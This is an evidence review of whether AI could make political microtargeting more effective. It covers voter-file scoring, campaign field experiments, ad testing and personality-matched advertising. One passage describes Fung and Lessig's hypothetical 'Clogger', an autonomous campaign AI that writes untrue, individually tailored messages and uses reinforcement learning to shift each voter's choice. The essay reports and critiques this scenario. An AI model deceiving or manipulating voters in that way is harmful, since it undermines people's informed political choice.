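# How much AI could add to political microtargeting: the evidence from campaign experiments

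## What political microtargeting is and what AI could add to it

Political microtargeting is the use of data about individual voters to decide whom a campaign contacts and what it says to each of them. Campaigns in many countries do some of it, but it has gone furthest in the United States. In *Data campaigning*, Baldwin-Philippi (2019) attributes this to heavy campaign spending and loose privacy rules. Journalists gave Barack Obama's data team much of the credit for his re-election in 2012. After 2016 they gave similar credit, or blame, to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm whose chief executive boasted of predicting the personality of every adult in America. Baldwin-Philippi found little evidence that the firm's personality profiles persuaded anybody.

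Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived worries about microtargeting. They can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost and answer voters who reply. How many votes that would win depends on what campaigns already do with data and which part of microtargeting the AI improves.

Microtargeting covers both targeting, which means choosing who receives a message, and tailoring, which means changing the message's content to fit the recipient. A campaign that mails one leaflet to 50,000 carefully chosen people is targeting without tailoring. It can also tailor without targeting, by writing to every household in the district, about pensions to the old and rents to the young.

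Researchers use the word "targeting" inconsistently. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, uses it to mean matching a message, its source or its setting to the person, and excludes sending a general message to a selected audience. Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, distinguishes targeting from tailoring much as above, but also uses "targeting" when software picks which of five finished advertisements is most likely to work on each viewer. This is tailoring, because the content changes with the person. A headline that "targeting works" can therefore be about either activity.

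### From the voter file to the message

An American campaign begins with the voter file, the list of registered voters that each state keeps. Nickerson and Rogers (2014) report in *Political Campaigns and Big Data* that the file contains each voter's address, date of birth, often a phone number, and the elections in which they voted. It does not show how they voted, which is secret, but some states list each voter's registered party. Analysts then add census figures and past results from the voter's precinct.

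Campaigns also buy commercial data, which matter less than their reputation suggests. According to Nickerson and Rogers, the most useful purchase is an up-to-date phone number. Estimates of education or home ownership are cheap. Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases cost more and cover few people, and most such variables add nothing to a prediction once the analyst knows how the person behaved in earlier elections. The richest information comes from voters themselves, when they donate, volunteer, answer a canvasser or open an email about taxes. A campaign sees only its own side's donors and volunteers, so it is better at identifying its supporters than its opponents.

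Analysts use this data to compute scores for each voter. They survey a sample of voters, fit a statistical model to the answers, and use the model to predict the answers of everyone else on the file. A support score estimates the chance that a voter prefers the party, and a turnout score estimates the chance that the voter will vote. *Modeling/Scores*, a guide for local campaigns from the Michigan Democratic Party, explains that half the people with a support score of 50 should back a Democrat. The score doesn't measure how moderate a voter is, so a group of people who all score 50 could be half left-wing activists and half Tea Party Republicans. The guide gives the example of a campaign that has time to talk to 100 voters in a district split evenly between the parties. If the campaign picks voters at random, about 50 of them will be Democrats. If it picks only from voters with support scores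 of at least 70, more than 70 will be.

Republicans do the same. The California Republican Party's *Modeled Scores* shows the national party's scores for about 18 million Californians. Nearly 13 million of them have a turnout score of 0.9 or higher, and only about 1.25 million have a Republican score between 0.4 and 0.6.

These predictions are useful for large groups but unreliable for individuals. The Pew Research Center compared five commercial voter files with what members of its survey panel reported after the 2016 election. The most accurate file predicted party correctly for 76 percent of people, and the least accurate did so for 59 percent. In one file, the quarter of panelists rated least likely to vote had an average turnout score of 27, but 68 percent of them voted.

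Persuadability is even harder to predict. A support score near 50 may mean that a voter is undecided, or that the model can't tell which side a committed voter is on. To find persuadable voters, analysts have to run a pilot experiment, see which kinds of people responded, and score the rest of the voter file accordingly. Obama's 2012 campaign did this with a large test of volunteer phone calls. Nickerson, who ran the campaign's experiments, reports in *Persuasion and Persistence* (2025) that the resulting score became central to its television, digital and field targeting. He also reports that high scorers were more likely to tell pollsters they were undecided, but this is weaker evidence than showing that they change their minds when called. In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), Hersh doubts that campaigns can predict persuadability with the data they have, arguing that no identifiable group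 in their databases is predictably and consistently persuadable.

The campaign uses these scores to choose an audience that suits its aim. For mobilization, which means getting existing supporters to vote, the natural audience is people with high support scores who may stay at home. For persuasion, which means changing whom people support, it is near-certain voters with middling support scores, or high persuadability scores if the campaign has them.

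Nickerson and Rogers use a hypothetical example to estimate the value of a good persuadability score. Suppose a message wins 2 extra supporters per 100 voters, which they place at the high end for expensive campaigns, in a state with 8.5 million voters. A campaign that can afford to contact a fifth of the state gains 34,000 votes if it chooses those voters at random. If it uses a score to find the fifth who respond three times as strongly as average, it gains 102,000 votes with the same number of contacts. For a campaign that can afford to contact four-fifths of the state, the gain from using the score falls from 200 percent to 50 percent, because the campaign has fewer people to leave out. The threefold response is an assumption that Nickerson and Rogers acknowledge is generous.

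Finally, the campaign chooses the message and the channel. According to Nickerson and Rogers, a volunteer talks to two to four people an hour when knocking on doors and 10 to 15 by phone. Mail, online advertisements and television reach far more people but hold each person's attention less well. By 2026, some campaigns were also using AI systems to hold text conversations with voters.

### How an experiment measures an effect

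A campaign cannot observe how the voters it phoned would have behaved without the calls, so it needs a comparison group. It splits a list of voters at random, calls one half and leaves the other half alone. With enough names, the halves differ only by chance in age, party and everything else, so a later gap in support between them is the effect of the calls. This gap, measured in percentage points, is called the persuasion effect.

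Turnout is easy to measure this way, since the voter file lists who voted. To measure vote choice, researchers have to survey both groups, and the treatment can change who agrees to answer. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, studied 56,000 Wisconsin voters whom a liberal group had randomly assigned to receive visits, calls or mail for Obama in October 2008, or to receive nothing. Only 12,442 completed the follow-up survey, and a visit made infrequent voters less willing to do so. Among survey respondents alone, the visits appeared to raise turnout, but the full voting records showed no such effect.

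A field experiment such as this one runs inside a real campaign, on voters who are free to hang up or throw the leaflet away. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, show them the message and then ask their views. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), paid participants either watched a video or talked with a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Support for the policy rose by about 13 points immediately afterwards, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. Survey experiments are cheap and precise, and nearly all the research on AI persuasion uses them, but they measure a message's effect on people who have sat through it, and no campaign can count on that much attention.

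Many of the people a campaign assigns to receive a message never receive it. During the Obama phone test, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls, a contact rate of 16 percent. The rate was 38 percent among people who later answered the survey, because people who answer a pollster's call are also more likely to answer a volunteer's. In this group, being assigned to a call raised Obama's share against Mitt Romney by 2.1 points. Most of those assigned never had the conversation, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. Nickerson puts it at 5.3 points.

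Comparing the people who took the call with the people nobody called is unreliable because, as Bailey and colleagues point out, voters who already like the candidate may be keener to talk to the candidate's canvassers. They would make any script look good. Researchers therefore compare everyone assigned to receive a call with everyone not assigned, then adjust for the contact rate. A manager deciding whether to run a phone bank needs the effect of assignment, while the 5.3 points is the figure to compare with a survey experiment.

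### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave this distinction its standard form in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which brought together older work on attitude change. People must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and understanding it, which happens more often among people who engage more with the subject. People then resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, provided they know enough to notice the conflict.

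Voters who follow politics closely receive most political messages but are well equipped to reject them. Inattentive voters might be easier to persuade, but they are less likely to see the messages.

Chen and colleagues argue that research on AI persuasion has mostly skipped the first step, which is getting people to talk to the AI. They tried to measure this by buying advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people a dollar to chat with a political chatbot. Although the offer came from a university, only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw it (under 1 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

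### Counting votes

A simple product puts these pieces together:

**net votes = people contacted × share exposed × persuasion effect given exposure × share that lasts to election day**

"Contacted" means that the campaign tried to reach the person, and "exposed" means that the person received and paid attention to the message. The two middle terms correspond to Zaller's two steps. The product assumes that the people contacted will vote, which is one reason campaigns filter persuasion lists by turnout score. The product is the number of votes gained, but the margin can change by twice that number, because a voter who switches sides adds one vote and takes one from the opponent, while a newly mobilized supporter only adds one. For mobilization, the rise in turnout replaces the persuasion effect.

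The Obama phone test provides a real value for each term. Multiplying 345,481 attempts by 16 percent and by 5.3 points gives roughly 2,900 votes in the days after the calls, if everybody the volunteers reached resembled those who answered the survey. Six to ten weeks later, about 80 percent of the effect remained, or roughly 2,300 votes. A survey in early June found no effect. The volunteers had called in January and February, so on these numbers the last term, and therefore the product, may have been close to zero by November. But the follow-up surveys were small, and the June estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the effect could still have been nearly as large as the original.

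AI could act on any of the four terms. Its uplift is the number of extra votes, or the reduction in cost per vote, compared with the best the campaign could do without AI. Data analysts use "uplift" more narrowly. In *Uplift and Persuasion*, a marketing-analytics guide, it means a randomized test combined with a model that predicts who responds. A hypothetical campaign with 100,000 voters on its list shows how the possible improvements differ in their effects.

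| Change | Contacted | Exposed | Effect if exposed | Share lasting | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best campaign without AI | 100,000 | 20% | 2 points | 50% | 200 |
| Better message, the same for everyone | 100,000 | 20% | 2.5 points | 50% | 250 |
| Message matched to each person | 100,000 | 20% | 2.6 points | 50% | 260 |
| Cheaper writing, savings spent on contacts | 110,000 | 20% | 2 points | 50% | 220 |
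| Two-way conversation with a chatbot | 100,000 | 1% | 6 points | 50% | 30 |

Tailoring messages with personal data accounts for 10 of the 60 added votes. The other 50 could have come from a better generic message, also written by AI and sent to everybody. Jacobs-Harukawa similarly separates "better advertisements", a gain any campaign can have by finding its strongest advertisement and showing it to everyone, from "better allocations", which require knowing something about each viewer.

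Cheaper writing helps a campaign only to the extent that writing was a significant expense. Postage, advertising space and callers' time cost the same whether a person or an AI drafts the text. In the last row of the table, a conversation is three times as persuasive as the leaflet but wins far fewer votes because hardly anyone starts one. It would match the leaflet if about 7 percent of the people on the list took part, and it would win 600 votes if 20 percent did.

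People who disagree about the threat mostly disagree about these terms. Skeptics can cite Kalla and Broockman, whose review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact in general elections almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters. On this view, AI would multiply an effect close to zero. Others hold that messages tailored with personal data are powerful, and that AI removes the cost that kept campaigns from using them widely. A third view is that tailoring matters little, and that AI matters because campaigns can now afford to hold a conversation with anyone willing to have one.

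## The view that campaigns persuade too few people for AI to matter

Skeptics expect AI to multiply an effect close to zero, because by the last weeks of a general election most voters know which party they prefer and have already heard the case for each side. They can hold this view even if they think AI writes well.

### What 49 field experiments found

The main evidence comes from Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They looked for every public study that credibly measured how mail, phone calls, visits, leaflets, television or online advertisements affected vote choice in American elections, and found 40, most of them randomized. They converted each result into percentage points of vote share and, where they could, into the effect on people the campaign had actually reached. They ignored effects reported only for subgroups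 picked after the fact, because a search through enough subgroups will find one that seems to respond. They averaged the results, giving more weight to precise studies and allowing the true effect to differ between studies.

Contact in the last two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is therefore that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it reaches, and the most optimistic reading is about one in 175. The 29 estimates behind this average varied no more than expected by chance.

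Most of the individual studies are far too small to show that the average effect is close to zero. One canvassing experiment has an interval from −64 to 112 points. Much of the average's precision comes from a single mail experiment, published by Alan Gerber in 2004, which found an effect of 0.01 points, give or take half a point. Going by the published intervals, that study accounts for about 70 percent of the weight in the average, and without it the interval around the average would be roughly twice as wide. The result is therefore more certain for mail than for any other form of campaigning. Kalla and Broockman also guess that television and online advertisements have zero effect, but they say they have less evidence for this.

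Evidence on personal contact was especially thin. The eight earlier estimates averaged −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with a small gain or a considerable loss. So Kalla and Broockman ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. The organization first recruited voters by mail to take wide-ranging online surveys, so that they would be less likely to connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and, once the right person had answered, delivered either a persuasive script or an unrelated one, such as a few questions about where the voter got the news. Kalla and Broockman compared only people who had come to the door, so everyone in the treatment group had received the message, and a null result could not be due to voters missing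 it.

The experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found an average effect of about −0.25 points, with a standard error of about 1. Combining them with earlier evidence on personal contact in the last two months of a campaign gives an effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain these small effects, because the same organization had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary the year before.

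"Zero" here means an effect too small to detect, and some elections are decided by very few votes. At the upper end of the first interval, a campaign that reached 100,000 voters would gain 550 votes. According to Kalla and Broockman's *Online Appendix*, the winning margin in one of the Pennsylvania legislative districts in these studies was 28 votes.

### Early persuasion fades

Campaigns persuade people when they start early. In four of the studies, researchers contacted voters well before a general election and measured the effect twice. In three of these, they also tested the same kind of contact near election day. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

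| Contest and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate 2016, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington legislature 2015, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All four early effects are statistically significant, but none of the later ones are. The television effect disappeared within a week. The later estimates have standard errors of 1.4 to 3.4 points, so an effect of a point or two could have remained undetected, but the original effects of 5 or 6 points mostly disappeared.

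Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what voters already know. In June, a leaflet may contain the only thing a voter has heard about a Senate candidate. By October, voters have learned more from news coverage and the other side's messages, and the party label on the ballot gives most of them the information they need. Fewer voters now hold views that conflict with their party's, so fewer have a reason to vote for the other party when a campaign tells them where the candidates stand.

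If this explanation is right, effects should be larger where the ballot gives no party cue. In experiments on ballot measures, the average effect was 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. For primaries it was 4.51 points, which Kalla and Broockman also describe as a clear effect, but the interval, from −1.40 to 10.42, includes zero. The evidence is therefore good for ballot measures but only suggestive for primaries. The claim that campaigns can't persuade voters holds, at most, for contests between a Democrat and a Republican.

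### When campaigns found persuadable voters

Even in those contests, Kalla and Broockman found a few late effects, all in unusual circumstances. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters, then wrote only to those who supported abortion rights, many of whom didn't realize that the Republican incumbent often disagreed with them. The letter corrected this mistake and moved recipients' votes by 3.9 points. This approach required an incumbent whose views differed from his state's, an issue voters cared about, and survey answers from everyone on the mailing list. Most voters don't answer surveys, so few campaigns could use the same approach.

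After its first experiments in 2016, Working America shifted its canvassing toward the kinds of voters who had responded and away from those who had reacted badly. In North Carolina, its canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move toward the Democrat and white voters away from him. The organization had not foreseen this, and it responded by dropping many white voters from its lists.

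In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman report that choosing the audience this way won an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in Ohio, and 9.3 in a Senate race in another state, compared with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. These would be very large effects, but the summary doesn't show the calculation, and the journal article's estimates are smaller. For the Ohio race, the article gives 2.75 points, with an interval from 0.30 to 5.20. Doubling this to get the change in the margin gives 5.5, close to the summary's figure. Doubling the larger of the article's two Senate estimates, 2.5 points, gives 5, not 9.3.

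The method was also weaker than in the main experiments because nobody assigned these voters at random. Kalla and Broockman compared how opinions changed among people the canvassers had reached and people they had not, which misleads if their opinions were already diverging. The four estimates for president and senator average about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1, and Kalla and Broockman warn that the significant results could be flukes.

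If the effects are real, they are a success for targeting, because the organization kept its message and changed its audience. AI can make it cheaper to analyze such pilot experiments, but someone still has to run them.

### Whether small averages hide large effects

An advertisement with an average effect near zero may still win over some kinds of voters and repel others. A campaign that can tell these voters apart would gain a lot from microtargeting, because it could show the advertisement only to those it wins over. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such differences in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed people in a new national sample either current presidential campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, and then asked about the candidates. They ran 59 experiments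 on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically significant. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and voters in battleground states responded much like those elsewhere. The effect on vote choice was about 1 percentage point larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a standard error of about 1 point, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. Matching advertisements to voters' party seemed to help among Democrats, who responded more strongly to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but not among Republicans.

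Coppock and colleagues conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying to target or tailor advertisements, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They compared people by party and by state, and did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, the traits that a psychological microtargeter would want to use. They also estimate that the true effect on vote choice varied across experiments with a standard deviation of 2 points, almost three times the average effect, though a formal test could not rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well.

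A later list of corrections, *Errata*, weakens the case for uniform effects a little further. The original article gave a P value of 0.96 for the test of whether effects on vote choice differed between groups of voters, which would mean the groups looked almost identical. The correct value is 0.0961, a borderline result. The matching test for candidate ratings did find differences (P = 0.0002). The study still makes very large hidden effects unlikely, at least for groups defined by party and state.

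The 2016 race was also about as hard a test as an advertiser could face, since nearly everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) used the 2020 presidential race to test two explanations for these small effects. Voters may be too loyal to their party to care about new information, or they may update their views roughly as a Bayesian would, so that a new fact matters less the more they already know. Broockman and Kalla showed 291 messages to 113,742 people in four survey experiments. Voters were easier to persuade about the candidates they knew less about, which supports the Bayesian explanation.

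This result supports the skeptics' view of presidential races, where a message in October rarely contains anything new, however well an AI writes it. The support is weaker for other races. Most voters know very little about a candidate for county judge or state legislature, so a campaign that could cheaply tell them something relevant might persuade more of them.

### One message or a whole campaign

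Field experiments usually measure the effect of one contact added to everything else voters see and hear. A hundred contacts might have an effect even if one does not. Kalla and Broockman accept this as a limit of their evidence, although they doubt that competition from other campaign messages explains their results. Working America's canvassers seldom competed with other canvassers. In an Election Day survey, 92 percent of voters they had not visited remembered seeing campaign advertisements on television, but only 24 percent remembered a campaign contacting them in person.

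*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a whole campaign's output. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the vote. The experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on how users rated the candidates, how much they knew about politics, how polarized they were or whether they voted.

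This is strong evidence that political advertising on those platforms in late 2020 had little effect on the people who saw it. It is weaker evidence about how well online persuasion could work, because the campaigns aimed most of their presidential advertisements at their own supporters, and requests for money were the most common type. The users also still saw television, news and their friends' posts. But the platforms offered campaigns some of the most detailed targeting available, and if targeted advertising were changing many minds, removing it for six weeks should have had a detectable effect.

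Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to receive digital advertisements, delivered more than 1.1 million impressions, and compared the Democratic share of the vote. They too found a very small effect. Because they used official returns, survey nonresponse could not distort the result.

Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that even the existing experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve. Some take place when voters' party loyalties are not fully engaged, and many test a single message apart from everything else voters hear in a real election. By this reasoning, large effects in AI persuasion experiments resemble those in the first column of the table above, where researchers reached people early and questioned them immediately.

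### Better advertisements still pay

If nearly every message has nearly the same tiny effect, better messages can add little, whether AI or people write them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) found in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* that the effects of advertisements vary more than this. They obtained the complete archive of candidate advertising tests that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had run through Swayable, a testing company, in 2018 and 2020. It held 146 survey experiments on 617 video advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. Because the archive was complete, nobody could have left out the failures.

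The average advertisement raised support for the candidate by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The last figure is close to the 0.7 points Coppock and colleagues found for 2016. In each set of races, the true effects of individual advertisements had a standard deviation of roughly half the average effect, so an advertisement that worked 50 percent better than average was not unusual.

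Campaigns could not have picked out the more effective advertisements by following familiar rules. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features that scholars or consultants consider important, including its tone, its messenger, the emotion it tried to evoke and how many facts it gave. Almost none of these features consistently predicted success, and those associated with stronger effects in 2018 often were not in 2020.

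Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* describes research in which Broockman and colleagues asked political practitioners to predict which messages would persuade the public. The practitioners did no better than members of the public, and they did not agree with one another. Campaigns may therefore have persuaded few people partly because they chose poor messages, a problem that testing can fix.

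Hewitt and colleagues use simulations to estimate how many votes a campaign would gain by testing its advertisements. They assume that television advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent, that a new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per respondent. A campaign with $1 million would do best to spend about a tenth of that making and testing alternatives, and would gain 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 expected without testing. A campaign with $5 million would gain 15,197 on top of 25,000. The larger campaign gains more because it can afford to test more advertisements and then show the winner to more people.

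These estimates assume that an advertisement that does 50 percent better in a survey also does 50 percent better in the field, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this. They also assume a price of $200 per vote, a figure from earlier research on television that already implies that advertising works. If a message in October truly has no effect, a message 50 percent better also has none. Several of the authors have worked for Swayable, which sells this kind of test, though their agreement with the company let them publish whatever they found.

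A skeptic can accept all of this and still expect little from AI, because the gains from choosing among more advertisements shrink quickly. If effects follow a bell curve with the spread Hewitt and colleagues found, and a campaign can measure each one perfectly, the best of 10 advertisements would be about 1.8 times as effective as the average one, and the best of 100 about 2.3 times. Making ten times as many advertisements would improve the best one by less than 30 percent, and the campaign would have to pay for ten times as many tests. AI would do more if it could raise the quality of all the advertisements or predict the results while surveying fewer people, and in either case the gain would come from a better generic message.

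### From old campaigns to AI

Several researchers have applied this argument to AI. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that predictions of AI swinging elections underestimate how hard mass persuasion is, because voters have limited attention and settled loyalties that cheaper political messages do not change. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found that half of the examples were not meant to deceive, and that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. It covers misinformation rather than microtargeting, but the reasoning is similar: making content cheaper to produce will not change much if production was never the obstacle.

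The field experiments support this reasoning better than skeptics usually notice, because the canvassers were already doing some of what people fear AI will do. Under Working America's script, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they currently supported, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. Voters heard a tailored message face to face from someone who could respond to them, yet the average effect in the last two months of the 2016 campaign was close to zero.

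But the average effect of past campaign tactics does not limit how well new ones can work. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Kalla and Broockman note that early experiments found conventional calls and mailings did almost nothing to get people to vote. Researchers then tried messages based on psychology, such as social pressure, and raised the average effect on turnout from about 0.2 percentage points to about 2. Kalla and Broockman draw the same lesson for persuasion and urge campaigns to keep trying new approaches.

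How far the small average effect in past experiments applies to AI depends on why it was small. If voters resist persuasion because they already know the candidates and their parties, a new method will meet the same resistance, and skeptics have good reason to expect little from AI. This is the more likely explanation for the small effect of late contact in presidential races, where leaflets, television and doorstep conversations have all had similar effects. If the messages were badly chosen or told voters nothing new, better ones could persuade more people, and there is good evidence that campaigns choose messages badly.

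The inference is sound for AI that writes more of the leaflets, emails and advertisements that campaigns already send. Even if a campaign doubled their effect from the best estimate of 0.13 points, it would persuade only about one in 400 of the voters it reached. The inference is much weaker for forms of contact that few experiments have tested, especially long conversations. Human canvassers have tried these on a small scale, and People's Action, an activist group, reported that its conversations cut Trump's margin by 3.1 points in 2020 among the voters it tested.

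## The view that personal data makes messages powerful

Messages with small average effects could still benefit from tailoring if each one suited only a few of the people who received it. Coppock and colleagues found evidence against this, but it covers party and state, not the personality traits and moral values that believers in psychological tailoring rely on.

The argument for tailoring is that people differ in what persuades them, that data about them reveals how they differ, and that a message that fits the person persuades better than one that doesn't. On this view, AI can write a fitting message for every voter, which no campaign could previously afford. A University of Oxford (2024) announcement gives the example of a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion, whose message would be very different from the one sent to a religious, conservative 61-year-old man who left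 education after high school.

Psychologists have some evidence for the early steps. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) cite research in which a computer given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. They also cite a review of 702 experimental tests, not confined to politics, which found that matching a message to its audience helps modestly, with a correlation of 0.17. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) argue that software had already made profiling people easy, and that the remaining obstacle was the labor of writing for each profile.

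Fung and Lessig present an extreme version of this argument in *How AI could take over elections and undermine democracy* (2023). They imagine Clogger, a machine that a campaign buys and leaves to run by itself. Its only goal is to get the candidate elected, and nothing in that goal requires its messages to be true. Clogger writes texts, emails and social media posts for each voter individually. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward, to find the series of messages most likely to change that person's vote. It adjusts the messages based on the voter's replies and what has worked on other people.

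Clogger combines tailoring, constant testing and conversation, and only tailoring requires personal data collected in advance. A real Clogger would also have trouble learning which messages win votes, because reinforcement learning needs a reward that the software can observe, and ballots are secret. It would have to learn from clicks, replies, donations or survey answers instead, and a committed supporter may click on a message that changes nobody's mind. Much of the evidence for psychological tailoring has the same weakness, because researchers measured clicks, purchases or opinions of the message instead of political support.

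### Personality-matched advertisements on Facebook

The best-known evidence comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked things that introverts tended to like, such as "Stargate" and "Computers", or that extraverts tended to like, such as "Making People Laugh". They identified these likes from a database of users who had taken a 100-question personality test.

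The first campaign showed women advertisements for a British beauty retailer, some written for introverts and some for extraverts. The second promoted a crossword app and tailored its advertisements to openness to experience, a trait that runs from preferring the familiar to seeking novelty. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Product and audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
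|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 16 | 8 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14 | 11 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matching beauty advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something. Only 390 of the 3.1 million women bought anything, so matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 per 100,000. Matching had no effect on clicks. For the crossword app, matching increased both clicks and installs, but the gain in installs came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often when the advertisement matched, though this difference was not statistically significant.

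A campaign without personality data would send everyone its best single advertisement, rather than deliberately sending introverts one written for extraverts. Only the third study, for a puzzle game, came close to comparing tailored advertising with that approach. Its audience was introverted on average, and an advertisement offering a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day brought 374 installs per 100,000 people, against 324 for the company's standard advertisement. Everyone in the tailored group received the same new text, so the gain of about 15 percent may have come partly from suiting introverts and partly from the text being a better advertisement in general. Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that general appeal does not explain the whole gain.

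Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a 2018 letter to the same journal. Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. Its software shows each advertisement to the users it predicts will respond, so the version with more sales may have been shown to women who were already more likely to buy.

The crossword app's advertisements were delivered unevenly. Among people low in openness, the only group in which matching raised installs, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one 8,926. Random assignment in equal shares would not have produced such a gap, though different budgets could explain some of it, and groups of unequal size can still be alike.

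Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was very unlikely to explain their results. In *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018), they also rejected a separate criticism that their findings refuted psychological targeting.

Advertisers still face the delivery problem. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, measured it in a live campaign on Meta by adding a third version of an advertisement to the usual two. Users saw the ordinary advertisement, but the delivery software also received text aimed at women. The hidden text alone raised women's share of the audience by 2.07 percentage points. Showing the text to users as well lowered women's share by 0.68 points. The software therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total movement, and people's reactions to what they saw accounted for the rest.

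A two-point change in the share of women could not by itself produce a 54 percent difference in sales. But delivery software also selects people on traits that the advertiser can't see. Sales were so rare that the matching and mismatched beauty advertisements differed by only 86 purchases, so small differences between audiences matter.

Even if delivery did not distort the results, they come from ads for cosmetics, crosswords and a puzzle game. Baldwin-Philippi notes that political beliefs are harder to shift than interest in a new product, and that people who recognize a political ad on social media treat it more skeptically than one for a consumer brand. But Michal Kosinski, one of the psychologists who ran the Facebook studies, considered psychological targeting an effective tool of digital propaganda, according to an article Andrews (2018) wrote for Stanford's business school during the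 Cambridge Analytica scandal.

### Messages that people rate as persuasive

Simchon and colleagues chose ten political advertisements that Facebook had shown to British users and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, more than 1,200 paid participants rated the advertisements' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and answered a personality questionnaire. Ratings fell by 0.07 or 0.08 points for each standard deviation between an advertisement's score and the participant's own openness score.

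They then asked AI systems to rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect was 0.03 with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

These smaller effects may be closer to what tailoring achieves. People high in openness tend to hold left-of-center views, so in the first two studies they may have preferred certain advertisements because they already liked the party behind them. When ChatGPT wrote two versions of the same advertisement, the politics stayed roughly the same and less than half of the effect remained. However, the rewritten versions may have differed less in style than the original advertisements, which would also weaken the effect.

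Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that they add up over a whole electorate. They simulated 100,000 responses and used a rating of 3 as the cutoff for being persuaded. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people.

But a person who rates an advertisement 3.1 instead of 2.9 has not necessarily changed their vote. Coppock and colleagues, who measured vote choice, estimated an effect of 0.7 percentage points, or 700 people per 100,000. It is hard to believe that matching a presidential advertisement's style to one personality trait would win more than three times as many votes as the advertisement itself.

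Matz and Teeny's group tried ChatGPT on a wider range of subjects, from iPhones to exercise and climate policy, with 1,788 participants in all. Their prompts were short, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In 30 of their 33 tests, people tended to prefer the messages that matched them, and in 20 the result was statistically significant.

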